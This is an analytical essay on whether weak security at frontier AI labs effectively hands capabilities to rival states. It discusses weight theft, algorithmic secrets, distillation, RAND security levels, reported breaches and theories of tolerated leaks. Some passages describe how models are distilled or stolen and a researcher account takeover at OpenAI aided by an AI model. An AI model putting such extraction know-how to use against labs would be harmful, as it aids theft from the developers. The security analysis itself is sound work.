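# Weak security at AI labs as tacit, deniable sharing of capabilities with rivals

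## What can leak from an AI lab, and how well it is guarded

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They sell access to their models over the internet but keep most of what goes into the models secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the models have become good at things governments care about, such as breaking into computer systems.

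Leakage is any transfer of a lab's technology to a rival that the lab has not openly decided to make. It includes network break-ins, employees who leave with documents, and customers who use the product to build an imitation of it. In late 2026, outside reviewers judged that two leading US labs could not reliably stop a capable state from taking their most valuable files, and some critics accuse the labs of giving the technology away.

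### What a rival could want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months on enormous datasets, and their final values determine what the model can do. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, focused its study of lab security on weights because all the other spending goes into producing them. Anyone reproducing GPT-4 from scratch would have needed the data, the unpublished methods and thousands of processor-years of computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

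A thief with the file skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture and enough chips to run the model. The architecture is the structure that the numbers slot into, and the thief may be able to infer it from the file itself. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running models of that time at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. Weights are worth stealing because they are very expensive to make but cheap to use.

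Theft also ends the developer's control over who uses a model and for what. The thief can undo the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force of about forty people from across the industry who are trying to make the highest level of protection available to US labs.

Still, although a stolen file is at first as good as the owner's copy, it does not contain the recipe, and the owner's next model will overtake it. The thief's stock of chips also limits how many copies can run at once, which matters a great deal if the plan is to run thousands. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them out easier to notice or block than copying a document. Two terabytes would take almost two days to transfer over a connection capped at 100 megabits per second.

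Algorithmic secrets are unpublished know-how about how to train or run models better. One might be a mixture of training data that works unusually well, or a change of method that gets the same result with half the computing. Thiergart said such a secret can be a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to secure than weights. RAND made a similar point about architecture, which can leave "in the mind of an engineer" and which many more employees need to know to do their jobs.

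A rival that obtains an algorithmic secret has more work to do than one that obtains model weights. It must train a model using the secret before it gains anything, which requires many chips, its own data, and engineers who can understand the technique and adapt it to a differently designed system. The gain then carries over to later models. Secrets therefore seem most valuable to a rival that is already close behind, and weights to one that is far behind but has spare chips.

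Distillation requires no break-in. It means training one model on a large number of a stronger model's answers, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if it uses roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology.

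Anthropic defends against imitation by showing users summaries of its model's reasoning instead of the full text. When it trained other models on transcripts with these summaries, they gained clearly less in coding and hacking than they did from the full reasoning, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round it. An imitator still needs a decent model of its own to start from and the chips to train it, and ends up with a partial copy. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to replicate Claude's abilities in this way.

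The three routes affect one another. Anthropic argued in the August report that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make the permitted ways of accessing a model more expensive, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### RAND's five security levels

People in the field rate how well a lab guards its weights on a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier labs. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and worked out what a lab would have to do to stop each class. Each security level (SL) is therefore defined by the class of attacker it is meant to stop.

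| Level | Attacks a lab at this level can probably stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
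| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the very best institutions | The strongest state services, when they want this target above others |

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 should also have everything SL1 and SL2 call for.

Both SL4 and SL5 involve attacks by states, and they differ in how badly the state wants the target. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4 operations a year. SL5 operations are rare even for them, because each one needs a dedicated team and research tailored to a single organisation. Whether SL4 would be enough for a frontier lab therefore depends on whether its weights are one target among a hundred or one of the two or three that a rival government cares about most. As models grow more valuable,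 it becomes harder to argue that they are only one target among a hundred.

RAND did not intend the scale as a certificate. It said that judging which real systems meet which level is challenging and "even controversial", and its experts agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can. The scale is also about weights, which RAND chose partly because they are easier to protect than a lab's other secrets, so a lab's SL rating may well overstate how well it protects its algorithmic secrets.

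### Where the labs stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched the practices of both labs, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times story.

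Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an SL rating depends on internal details, such as how many people can reach the weights and through what software. An outsider who cannot see those details may miss a good defence and rate the company too low, or miss a weakness and rate it too high. The objection is much weaker against the larger finding that the companies fall short of SL4, because Anthropic had already conceded as much in public.

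According to its August risk report, Anthropic designed its current safeguards for weights to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope". The company concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher bar. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so depending on how sophisticated an insider has to be to fall out of scope, Anthropic's description of its security fits "just below SL3" about as well as it fits SL3.

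According to ai.rud.is, the report lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people before anyone gets access and limits on how fast data can leave. The public version blacks out the caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work. Anthropic expects the problem to get worse because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because it thinks the models' capabilities are improving faster than its defences.

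In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few advanced ones doing some of SL4 and others much further back. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published one. If her guess and the December reviews are at all comparable, the two leading labs moved up by at most one level in eighteen months, while their models improved enormously.

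A rival who got into an AI lab might now also come away with discoveries the lab has not disclosed. In the same week as the Financial Times story, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, warned that AI companies had made such discoveries and that they threaten some of the encryption in use today.

Rosen told the newspaper that moving up the scale would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). These measures could slow the development of new models, which is one reason labs have not done more of them. SL5 is harder still, and Thiergart said no company could reach it alone. Thiergart also said it was an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running models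 for customers.

A break-in at OpenAI on 25 July 2026 gives some idea of what the ratings mean in practice. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron "chained two critical vulnerabilities to compromise multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts", according to the firm, as quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The three researchers used Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's competitor. From the accounts they reached an internal code repository, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). They then reported the flaws to OpenAI.

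Hacktron reached staff accounts and code. Model weights take up terabytes, and a lab can keep them behind further barriers, so the episode cannot settle OpenAI's SL rating. It bears more directly on algorithmic secrets, because many of them are written in a lab's code. Three people with a commercial AI model got that far, and a state intelligence service has far more people and money and no intention of reporting what it finds.

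### What is publicly known about thefts

Weak protection does not prove theft, and no public evidence shows that a foreign government holds a stolen copy of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The December reports were about exposure to theft, and nobody quoted in them said that a state had taken weights from either company.

Some smaller leaks and breaches are publicly known. By 2024 RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use several models for about two weeks,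 including Mythos Preview, which was then unreleased. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached any model weights.

Most of these cases came to light because the material turned up in public or a company chose to disclose them. A state that stole weights would have every reason to use them quietly. RAND observed that most intrusions by the most capable groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no such theft has happened. If, for illustration, one such theft in ten became public within a few years, hearing nothing in that time would lower the odds that a particular theft had happened by only a tenth.

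None of this makes a theft likely. A state that could steal from a lab may still decide not to, because its best teams are busy elsewhere, because it lacks the chips to make much use of the file, or because distillation gives it enough of what it wants at less risk.

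## The charge that weak security gives AI away to rivals

Critics of the labs often say that weak security gives technology away, usually to China. They disagree about what to do, but the charge has changed little since early 2024.

### Who has made the charge

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that his "own assumption" was that all the US labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. He thought that bribing the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops would be enough. According to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024), he was then arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended its decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen said that OpenAI must "be immediately nationalized", then explained that he did not want the government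 to step in. He was trying to show how foolish he found OpenAI's turn to secrecy, so his claim about nightly downloads was partly a debating point.

Three months later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, quoted Andreessen's remarks in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs were handing China the key secrets "on a silver platter", and that selling them directly "would at least be more honest". He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and public evidence does not settle whether he was right.

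Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a US firm that works on AI and national security, interviewed more than a hundred specialists for their April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They called all the US frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). They said the labs would have to change their culture and management fundamentally to stop "giving away the crown jewels" of US technology. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. That is the most serious factual claim in any version of the charge, but it rests on anonymous insiders and nobody has confirmed it publicly.

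In May 2026 Anthropic, one of the accused labs, made a version of the charge itself. *2028* (2026), its policy paper on how the US could stay ahead of China, argues that "we have let the CCP's AI efforts trail closely up the frontier curve". In the paper's account, the US and its allies did this by allowing Chinese firms to get round export controls on chips and to distil US models. The paper does not set out to fix the security of the labs' own weights.

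The newest version of this charge appeared on 6 December 2026, two days after the Financial Times reported on the labs' security ratings. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Harjas (2026) starts from Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI and argues that labs racing to build a superhuman automated researcher risk handing it straight to China.

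The five want different things, so accepting the charge does not settle which policy to support. Andreessen objected to closed development, while Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to help secure the labs. The Harrises worked out how a secure national project might run. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Harjas thinks America should not let its labs advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by a state.

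All five can make the charge without claiming that a lab wants China to have its technology. Aschenbrenner blames competition. A lab that accepts security measures that slow it by 10% may lose to other US labs, even though the country would be better off if they all accepted the delay. The Harrises mostly blame executives who underestimate foreign spies. In a footnote, they also include a former OpenAI researcher's guess that the company knows China has probably got in and does not care, because the government would "at most slap them on the wrist". The researcher admitted having no direct knowledge. Even if the guess is right, it would show only that OpenAI was indifferent to the intrusion, not that it wanted to share its technology.

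### The argument step by step

Set out as an argument, the charge has four premises:

1. A rival state wants the frontier labs' technology and will try to get it.
2. The labs' protection cannot stop it.
3. The labs know this and carry on developing the technology anyway.
4. A rival that takes the technology ends up with what it would have had if the lab had given it away.

The conclusion is that the labs are, in effect, giving their technology to the rival.

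There is good evidence that Chinese companies want the technology. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, said that companies based in China were distilling US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). However, she listed whether the Chinese government helps these companies as a question for US intelligence to answer.

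The labs' ratings, at or just below SL3, support the claim that they could not stop a state that made a serious attempt. The labs also know this. Anthropic has conceded it in its risk report, and according to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on its own security scale in 2024, when a lab would need level 4 to have a chance against the strongest states. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to deal with foreign spies (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The hiring shows that the company takes the threat seriously, but it is also slight evidence against the claim that labs know about the danger and do nothing.

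Even if the first three premises are true, the argument is missing a step, because weak protection gives a rival nothing until the rival successfully exploits it. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped how important AGI would be, and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts.

Toner listed some cases of theft. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted the engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage for taking chip documents from Google. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. These cases make it easy to believe that algorithmic secrets and data have leaked, but no state got the weights of a frontier model in any of them.

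For weights, then, the public evidence supports the weaker charge that the labs leave rivals an opportunity to steal them, which the rivals may or may not have used.

### Theft compared with an open grant

The last premise is that a rival that does use it is as well off as one that received a gift. The fair comparison is with an open grant, in which a lab or its government announces that it will share a model and then does so properly.

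| | Open grant | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Weights, code, training methods and documentation together | Whatever the thief managed to reach |
| Updates | New versions, if the agreement covers them | None, unless the thief still has access |
| Technical support | The owner's engineers can answer questions | None, unless the thief recruits some of them |
| Timing | When the owner is ready | When the thief gets in, possibly before release |
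| Conditions | Limits on use, inspections, something in return | None |
| Knowledge | Both sides know what changed hands | The owner may not know, and the thief cannot check with the owner |

Stealing a model's weights doesn't give a rival the recipe for the next model. Aschenbrenner is very worried about theft, but he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe "doesn't do that much for the CCP". A lab that openly shared a model with a rival could also provide the code, the data and some engineers to explain them. A thief has to get these separately, for example by hiring someone who knows the secrets. Aschenbrenner thought a Chinese lab might offer such a person $100 million.

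Distillation fits the charge even less well, because it yields only a partial copy of a model. According to Toner, it lets Chinese developers speed up or skip some stages of building their own models, often by supplying training data. Calling distillation a gift of the model is an exaggeration, although the data may well be valuable.

A stolen model also goes out of date, probably faster than it used to. In November 2026, an independent monitoring group estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A model that would have stayed near the frontier for a year might now stay there for six months.

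Andreessen's nightly downloads would solve this problem for the thief, because someone with permanent access gets every update. But if China had been downloading everything since 2024, it would be a little surprising for its best models to still be behind. Anthropic put the US lead in May 2026 at several months or more, though it acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The downloads may not be happening, or not on that scale. It is also possible that they are happening but China lacks the chips to make full use of them, or is hiding its best models. The lead makes the most extreme version of Andreessen's assumption less likely, but does not refute him.

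A rival that steals a model avoids the conditions a lab could attach to sharing it openly. The lab could demand safety tests, inspections or access to the rival's research, and could threaten to withhold the next version if the rival broke the terms. Harris and Harris described a scenario, considered a real possibility by their national security interviewees, in which China waits until a US lab is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, then steals what it needs and sabotages the lab's further work. That would leave the lab much worse off than if it had shared the model openly.

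When one side grants capabilities to the other, each knows roughly what the other has, but an owner that doesn't notice a theft goes on planning around a lead that may no longer exist. The Harrises argued that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because US agencies do not spy on US companies. The thief is also uncertain, because it cannot ask the lab whether the stolen file is its best model or a decoy.

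Theft could come much closer to a grant if the stolen model can do AI research by itself. Such a model can help explain its own workings and build its successor, so the thief gets some of the technical support and updates that stolen weights normally lack. Aschenbrenner worried most about this kind of theft in 2024, and Harjas makes the same case in 2026.

The charge is less speculative than it was. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50%, because Anthropic also had good reason to give its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive. On either estimate, someone who stole Anthropic's best model today would also get a useful research assistant.

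### What a stolen model is worth without enough chips

A shortage of chips greatly affects how much a rival gains from a model, whether the rival stole it or received it as a gift. Because the shortage applies in both cases, it does little to show that theft and gifts differ.

China is severely short of computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the US tightened its restrictions. Chinese firms partly make up for the shortage by smuggling chips and renting data centres abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on US chips in Southeast Asia.

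A simple formula gives a feel for what this would mean for a stolen automated researcher. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software depends on research labour *L*, human or AI, and on the computing power *C* available for experiments:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Suppose a stolen model multiplied a rival's research labour by ten while the rival's computing power for experiments stayed the same. The rival's progress would speed up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

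If the US and the rival had equal research labour but the US had 11 times the computing power, the US would still progress 11^0.45, or about 2.9, times as fast. AIs that do research also need chips to run on, so the rival could run fewer of them. If the rival also had only one-eleventh of the labour, the US would progress 11 times as fast. The formula is crude, and the elevenfold gap assumes policies that the US has not fully adopted. Still, it suggests that a rival could draw level with the US on the day of a theft, and that the US would then start to pull ahead again.

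Harjas writes that such a theft would erase America's advantage "at the worst possible moment", and the formula does not resolve that worry. Aschenbrenner cares about the lead because it allows time to make AI safe. He thought a lead of one or two years might be enough, but a month or two would not be.

A shortage of chips may make stealing algorithmic secrets more attractive. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that most gains in AI capabilities had historically come from using more computing power, and that better algorithms were no substitute for it. But in December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, while still calling computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

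The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because labs need computing power to find better algorithms. They have to run many experiments, most of which presumably lead nowhere, while using a better method once it is found may take far less computing power. A thief who takes the method gets the result of those experiments without running them, and a country short of chips would find the experiments the hardest part to do itself.

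The final training runs are more manageable. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If a chip like Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for 100 days. This is expensive, but China's largest companies could probably do it with the chips they rent abroad.

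Aschenbrenner estimated that stolen secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. The lower figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival that gained 16 months' worth of advances it did not already have could make up for an elevenfold shortage of chips in training.

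A real thief would probably gain less than this. Some of the advances behind Epoch's figure are public, a competent rival would find others on its own, and some help only on large clusters of chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* discusses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for a large Meta model. The methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

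DeepSeek's efficiency also shows why it is a mistake to treat every Chinese advance as stolen. Toner warned the senators against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes solely from theft. She called China's AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. The Harrises, though alarmed about spying, agree that Chinese labs would be serious contenders without it. A Chinese model that comes close to an American one is therefore not, by itself, evidence of theft. If a Chinese lab steals a method it would have found on its own in six months, the theft saves it six months.

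Weak security is most like a gift when the rival obtains algorithmic secrets. A training method works equally well whether it was stolen or given, provided the rival has engineers who can apply it, and China has many. A rival that steals weights gets the current model but probably not its successors, at least until models can do most of the work of building them. Distillation gives the rival less than that. The claim that weak security has the "same effect as a gift" is therefore too strong in general, though it will become more accurate as AI takes over more of AI research.

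The charge is also about what the rival receives, and it leaves open what the lab wanted. The rival gets the same file whether the lab failed to stop the theft or quietly welcomed it.

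## Telling a tolerated leak from an unwanted one

People outside a company or government usually learn only that a technology leaked. To judge whether the owner wanted the leak, they have to work out what the owner knew and what it could have done about it.

### Five states of mind

Inability means the owner wants to stop a leak but cannot do so without unacceptable sacrifices. A negligent owner does not want the leak and could stop it without such sacrifices, but fails to. A wilfully blind owner avoids finding out whether there is a leak, because knowing would oblige it to act. Toleration means the owner knows about the leak and could stop it, but lets it continue because it sees some advantage in it. In a disguised transfer, the owner arranges for the rival to get the technology and makes it look like theft.

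Four questions help to tell these apart.

| | Does the owner know? | Could it stop the leak at a price it pays elsewhere? | Does it gain? | Would it still leave the leak alone if the gain vanished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Perhaps | No | Usually not | Yes, for lack of a choice |
| Negligence | Usually not | Yes | Only by accident | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | It suspects, and avoids checking | Usually | It gains from not knowing | No, it would check |
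| Toleration | Yes | Yes | Yes, or it expects to | No, it would stop the leak |
| Disguised transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes, or it expects to | No, it would not have arranged it |

The question about price refers to what the owner spends on other things of similar importance, because an owner can call almost any cost unacceptable. The last question is included because an owner can gain from a leak it never wanted. A lab may benefit if its stolen model becomes an industry standard, but that doesn't mean it allowed the theft.

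Knowing that a lab's security is weak is also different from knowing that someone has breached it. US courts draw a similar distinction. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not.

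The table has no separate row for recklessness. A lab that knows its security is weak, but has no particular sign of a leak, counts as negligent if it has the means to do better. Proving that a lab knew its security was weak therefore does not show that it tolerated a leak.

Toleration and disguised transfer get nearly the same answers in the table, except on whether the owner did anything to help. Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* draws a similar distinction among states that benefit from private hackers. According to *Projecting Power*, Mannan's (2020) review of the book, some states delegate work to hackers and supervise them closely, others support hackers who share their aims, and others passively tolerate what hackers do. Maurer treats these as points on a spectrum that states can move along.

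Owners of technology could move along a similar spectrum. An owner might begin by not dismissing a spy, then delay a software update that would lock him out, and finally move a useful file to where the spy can reach it. The last step is clearly a transfer, but delaying the update is harder to classify.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab reports that an old server gives outsiders a way into the training code. The repair would mean pausing training for two weeks, and the managers put it off until after the next launch. A rival then gets in and copies the code. The managers knew about the hole but not about the intruder, and they gained nothing from the theft. They could have made the repair, since they had paused training for two weeks that spring to install faster chips, so the leak was a result of negligence. It would have been a result of inability if the rival had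 used a flaw that no check within the lab's means would have found.

At another lab, the head of security notices large transfers to an unfamiliar address every night. She thinks somebody is probably copying the model weights and asks for an outside audit. The lawyers point out that a government contract requires the lab to report any confirmed theft, and that a report would delay a large sale. The chief executive turns down the audit to avoid confirming a leak that the lab thinks is likely, which is wilful blindness. Without the duty to report, the chief executive would have wanted to find out.

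Now suppose there were no strange transfers, and the chief executive declined the same audit because it cost $5 million and the lab had paid for one the year before. That would be ordinary budgeting, or at worst negligence, but the two refusals would look the same to an outsider.

A lab could also avoid learning about a leak by commissioning an audit and keeping the suspicious records from the auditors. Pentalpha, the company accused in *Global-Tech*, did something similar with patents. It copied a competitor's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer found nothing, and Pentalpha went ahead.

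In the last case, a government's counter-intelligence officers discover that an engineer is passing a lab's methods for keeping models under control to a rival state. They could arrest him, but they leave him alone because they think the methods will make the rival's models less dangerous. A year later the rival publishes better methods of its own, and the officers arrest the engineer within a week. This is toleration, and the timing of the arrest suggests that they allowed the leak for the sake of safety. If the officers had got the engineer his job, the leak would be a disguised transfer.

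The lab in this case may know nothing about it. "The owner" is often several organisations, or several people in one organisation, and they can differ in what they know about a leak and whether they want it. Officers may also leave a spy in place to find out who he reports to. They would then see an advantage in the leak without wanting the rival to have the technology.

### Why Washington rarely punishes leaks

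The best-developed theory of leaks that an owner allows on purpose is about the US government and the press. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, tried to explain why the government condemns leaks of classified information so fiercely but punishes them so rarely. He interviewed about two dozen current and former officials and requested records from a dozen agencies.

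Almost any deliberate leak of classified information probably breaks at least one criminal statute, and the Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison. Leaks are still common. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. In a survey from the same decade, 42% of senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press. Yet by 2013 the government had brought only about a dozen criminal cases over leaks in 96 years, eight of them under President Obama. Pozen estimated that prosecutors had indicted someone for fewer than 0.3% of leaks, counting only those that officials had reported to them or documented publicly.

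The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to find and that putting them on trial would expose more secrets. Pozen accepts that both difficulties are real but argues that they cannot account for so few cases, because the government leaves so many of its powers unused:

- Between 2005 and 2009 the FBI opened 26 investigations into leaks that intelligence agencies had reported, and identified suspects in 14. It may have picked the easier cases, but it managed this while the Justice Department's own rules discouraged prosecutors from forcing journalists to name their sources.
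- Agencies do not report most leaks to the Justice Department. A Senate study in the 1970s looked at thirty recent leaks and found that agencies had reported three.
- In 1980 Congress passed a law that helps courts handle classified evidence safely, and it had leak cases in mind. There was no noticeable rise in prosecutions.
- Agencies can dismiss leakers or withdraw their access to secrets without any trial. The State, Energy and Treasury departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no records of having punished anyone in this way for a suspected leak to the press.

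From all this Pozen infers that senior officials have largely chosen to be lenient, because leaks are useful to them.

Many apparent leaks are disclosures that somebody in authority wanted. Pozen calls a disclosure a plant if the president or close aides approved it, and a leak if nobody with the authority to approve it did. Most fall in between, and he calls these "pleaks". For example, a senior official who has permission to talk to a reporter about a subject might reveal a detail that nobody cleared. How far a disclosure counts as authorised depends on how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure suits the president's aims, and whether the president would accept this person making it in this way.

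Pleaks are awkward to punish. An investigator who pursues one may find that the official's boss encouraged it, or that the White House added details to the same story. Officials who pleak also have a reason to oppose strict enforcement, since they could be punished themselves.

Pozen argues that the government spares people who leak against its wishes because "plants need to be watered with leaks". He gives the example of news stories in which unnamed officials described the CIA's secret drone strikes in Yemen and mentioned that the Yemeni government had agreed to them. If the White House planted these stories, it could defend the strikes in public without an official confirmation that might have embarrassed Yemen's leaders. But this works only while readers think the stories might be real leaks. If the government punished every real leak, everyone would know that any unpunished leak was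 a plant.

To illustrate how much cover this provides, suppose that officials wanted 60 out of 100 disclosures and did not want the other 40. If the government punishes nobody, a reader should think it 60% likely that officials wanted any given disclosure. If it punishes nine in ten of the unwanted ones, only four of those remain among 64 unpunished disclosures, and the probability that officials wanted an unpunished disclosure rises to 94%. If it punishes one in ten, the probability rises only to 62.5%. The need for cover is therefore a good reason to spare some unwanted leakers, but a poor reason to spare almost all of them.

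Pozen could reply that people don't calculate like this. He reports that Obama's eight cases were enough to bring accusations that the White House prosecuted leaks it disliked while supplying its own. He also argues that leaks help presidents more generally, because "a leaky government is, over time, a trustworthy government", and people give more power to a government if they expect to hear about its abuses.

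He does not claim that anyone designed this system. He says he cannot directly establish what many of the officials intended, or rule out that leaky offices simply gained influence and spread their habits. This matters for applying the theory elsewhere, because an organisation can benefit from leaks for decades without anyone in it deciding to allow them.

### The case that Washington is constrained

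Rahul Sagar, then a political scientist at Princeton, accepted much of the theory in *Creaky Leviathan*, a reply published the same year. He found Pozen's account of pleaks very convincing but doubted that it explains why the government puts up with leaks that do it serious harm.

He first asked whether planted leaks break the law at all. Presidents and their agents might argue that they have the right to release information as they see fit. If they are right, nobody should expect prosecutions for planted leaks, and the gap between the harsh law and its rare enforcement is smaller than it seems.

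Sagar also doubted that sparing real leakers does much to hide the plants. Ordinary readers may not ask whose interests a disclosure serves, but journalists, members of Congress and foreign intelligence agencies do. In the drone case, Senator John McCain and several commentators gave good reasons to think that the White House was the source, even though some other leakers had gone unpunished. If the people who matter most can spot a plant anyway, the government gains little by letting real leaks go.

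The most damaging leaks are the hardest for the theory to explain. Sagar pointed to disclosures about how the National Security Agency collects intelligence. A specific law forbids publishing such material, and he could see no official interest that publication served. Pozen describes informal penalties, such as a loss of standing among colleagues, that restrain senior officials, but he admits that they have little effect on the junior staff who are typically behind the real leaks. If the US government wanted only useful leaks, it would presumably at least threaten the publishers in such cases, but it had not done so.

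Sagar put this down to legal, technical and political limits. If prosecutors regularly forced American journalists to name their sources, leakers would go to publishers abroad. Lie detectors are unreliable, so testing everyone would not solve the problem. The press treats almost any action against journalists as an attack on the First Amendment, and campaign groups defend people who present themselves as whistleblowers. Both have support from a public that has distrusted official secrecy for half a century.

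Sagar compared the Justice Department to a guard dog that has good teeth but does not bite trespassers. Pozen concludes that the dog does not want to bite. Sagar suggests instead that it has learned that the person who put it there will kick it for biting.

He also doubted that anyone could tell whether leniency had helped the government overall. Leaks about Vietnam and Iraq may have contributed to a long decline in trust, the opposite of what one would expect from Pozen's argument about trust. The harm from a leak is often secret too, so outsiders see only part of it.

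Sagar and Pozen disagree partly about whether political backlash limits what a government can do or is just something it would rather avoid. President Reagan tried to use lie detectors more widely and to control contacts with the press, but gave up after three weeks when journalists protested and his own secretary of state rebelled. Sagar could cite this as evidence that backlash does limit governments. Pozen takes it to show that the obstacle was the trouble serious enforcement would cause, not law or technology.

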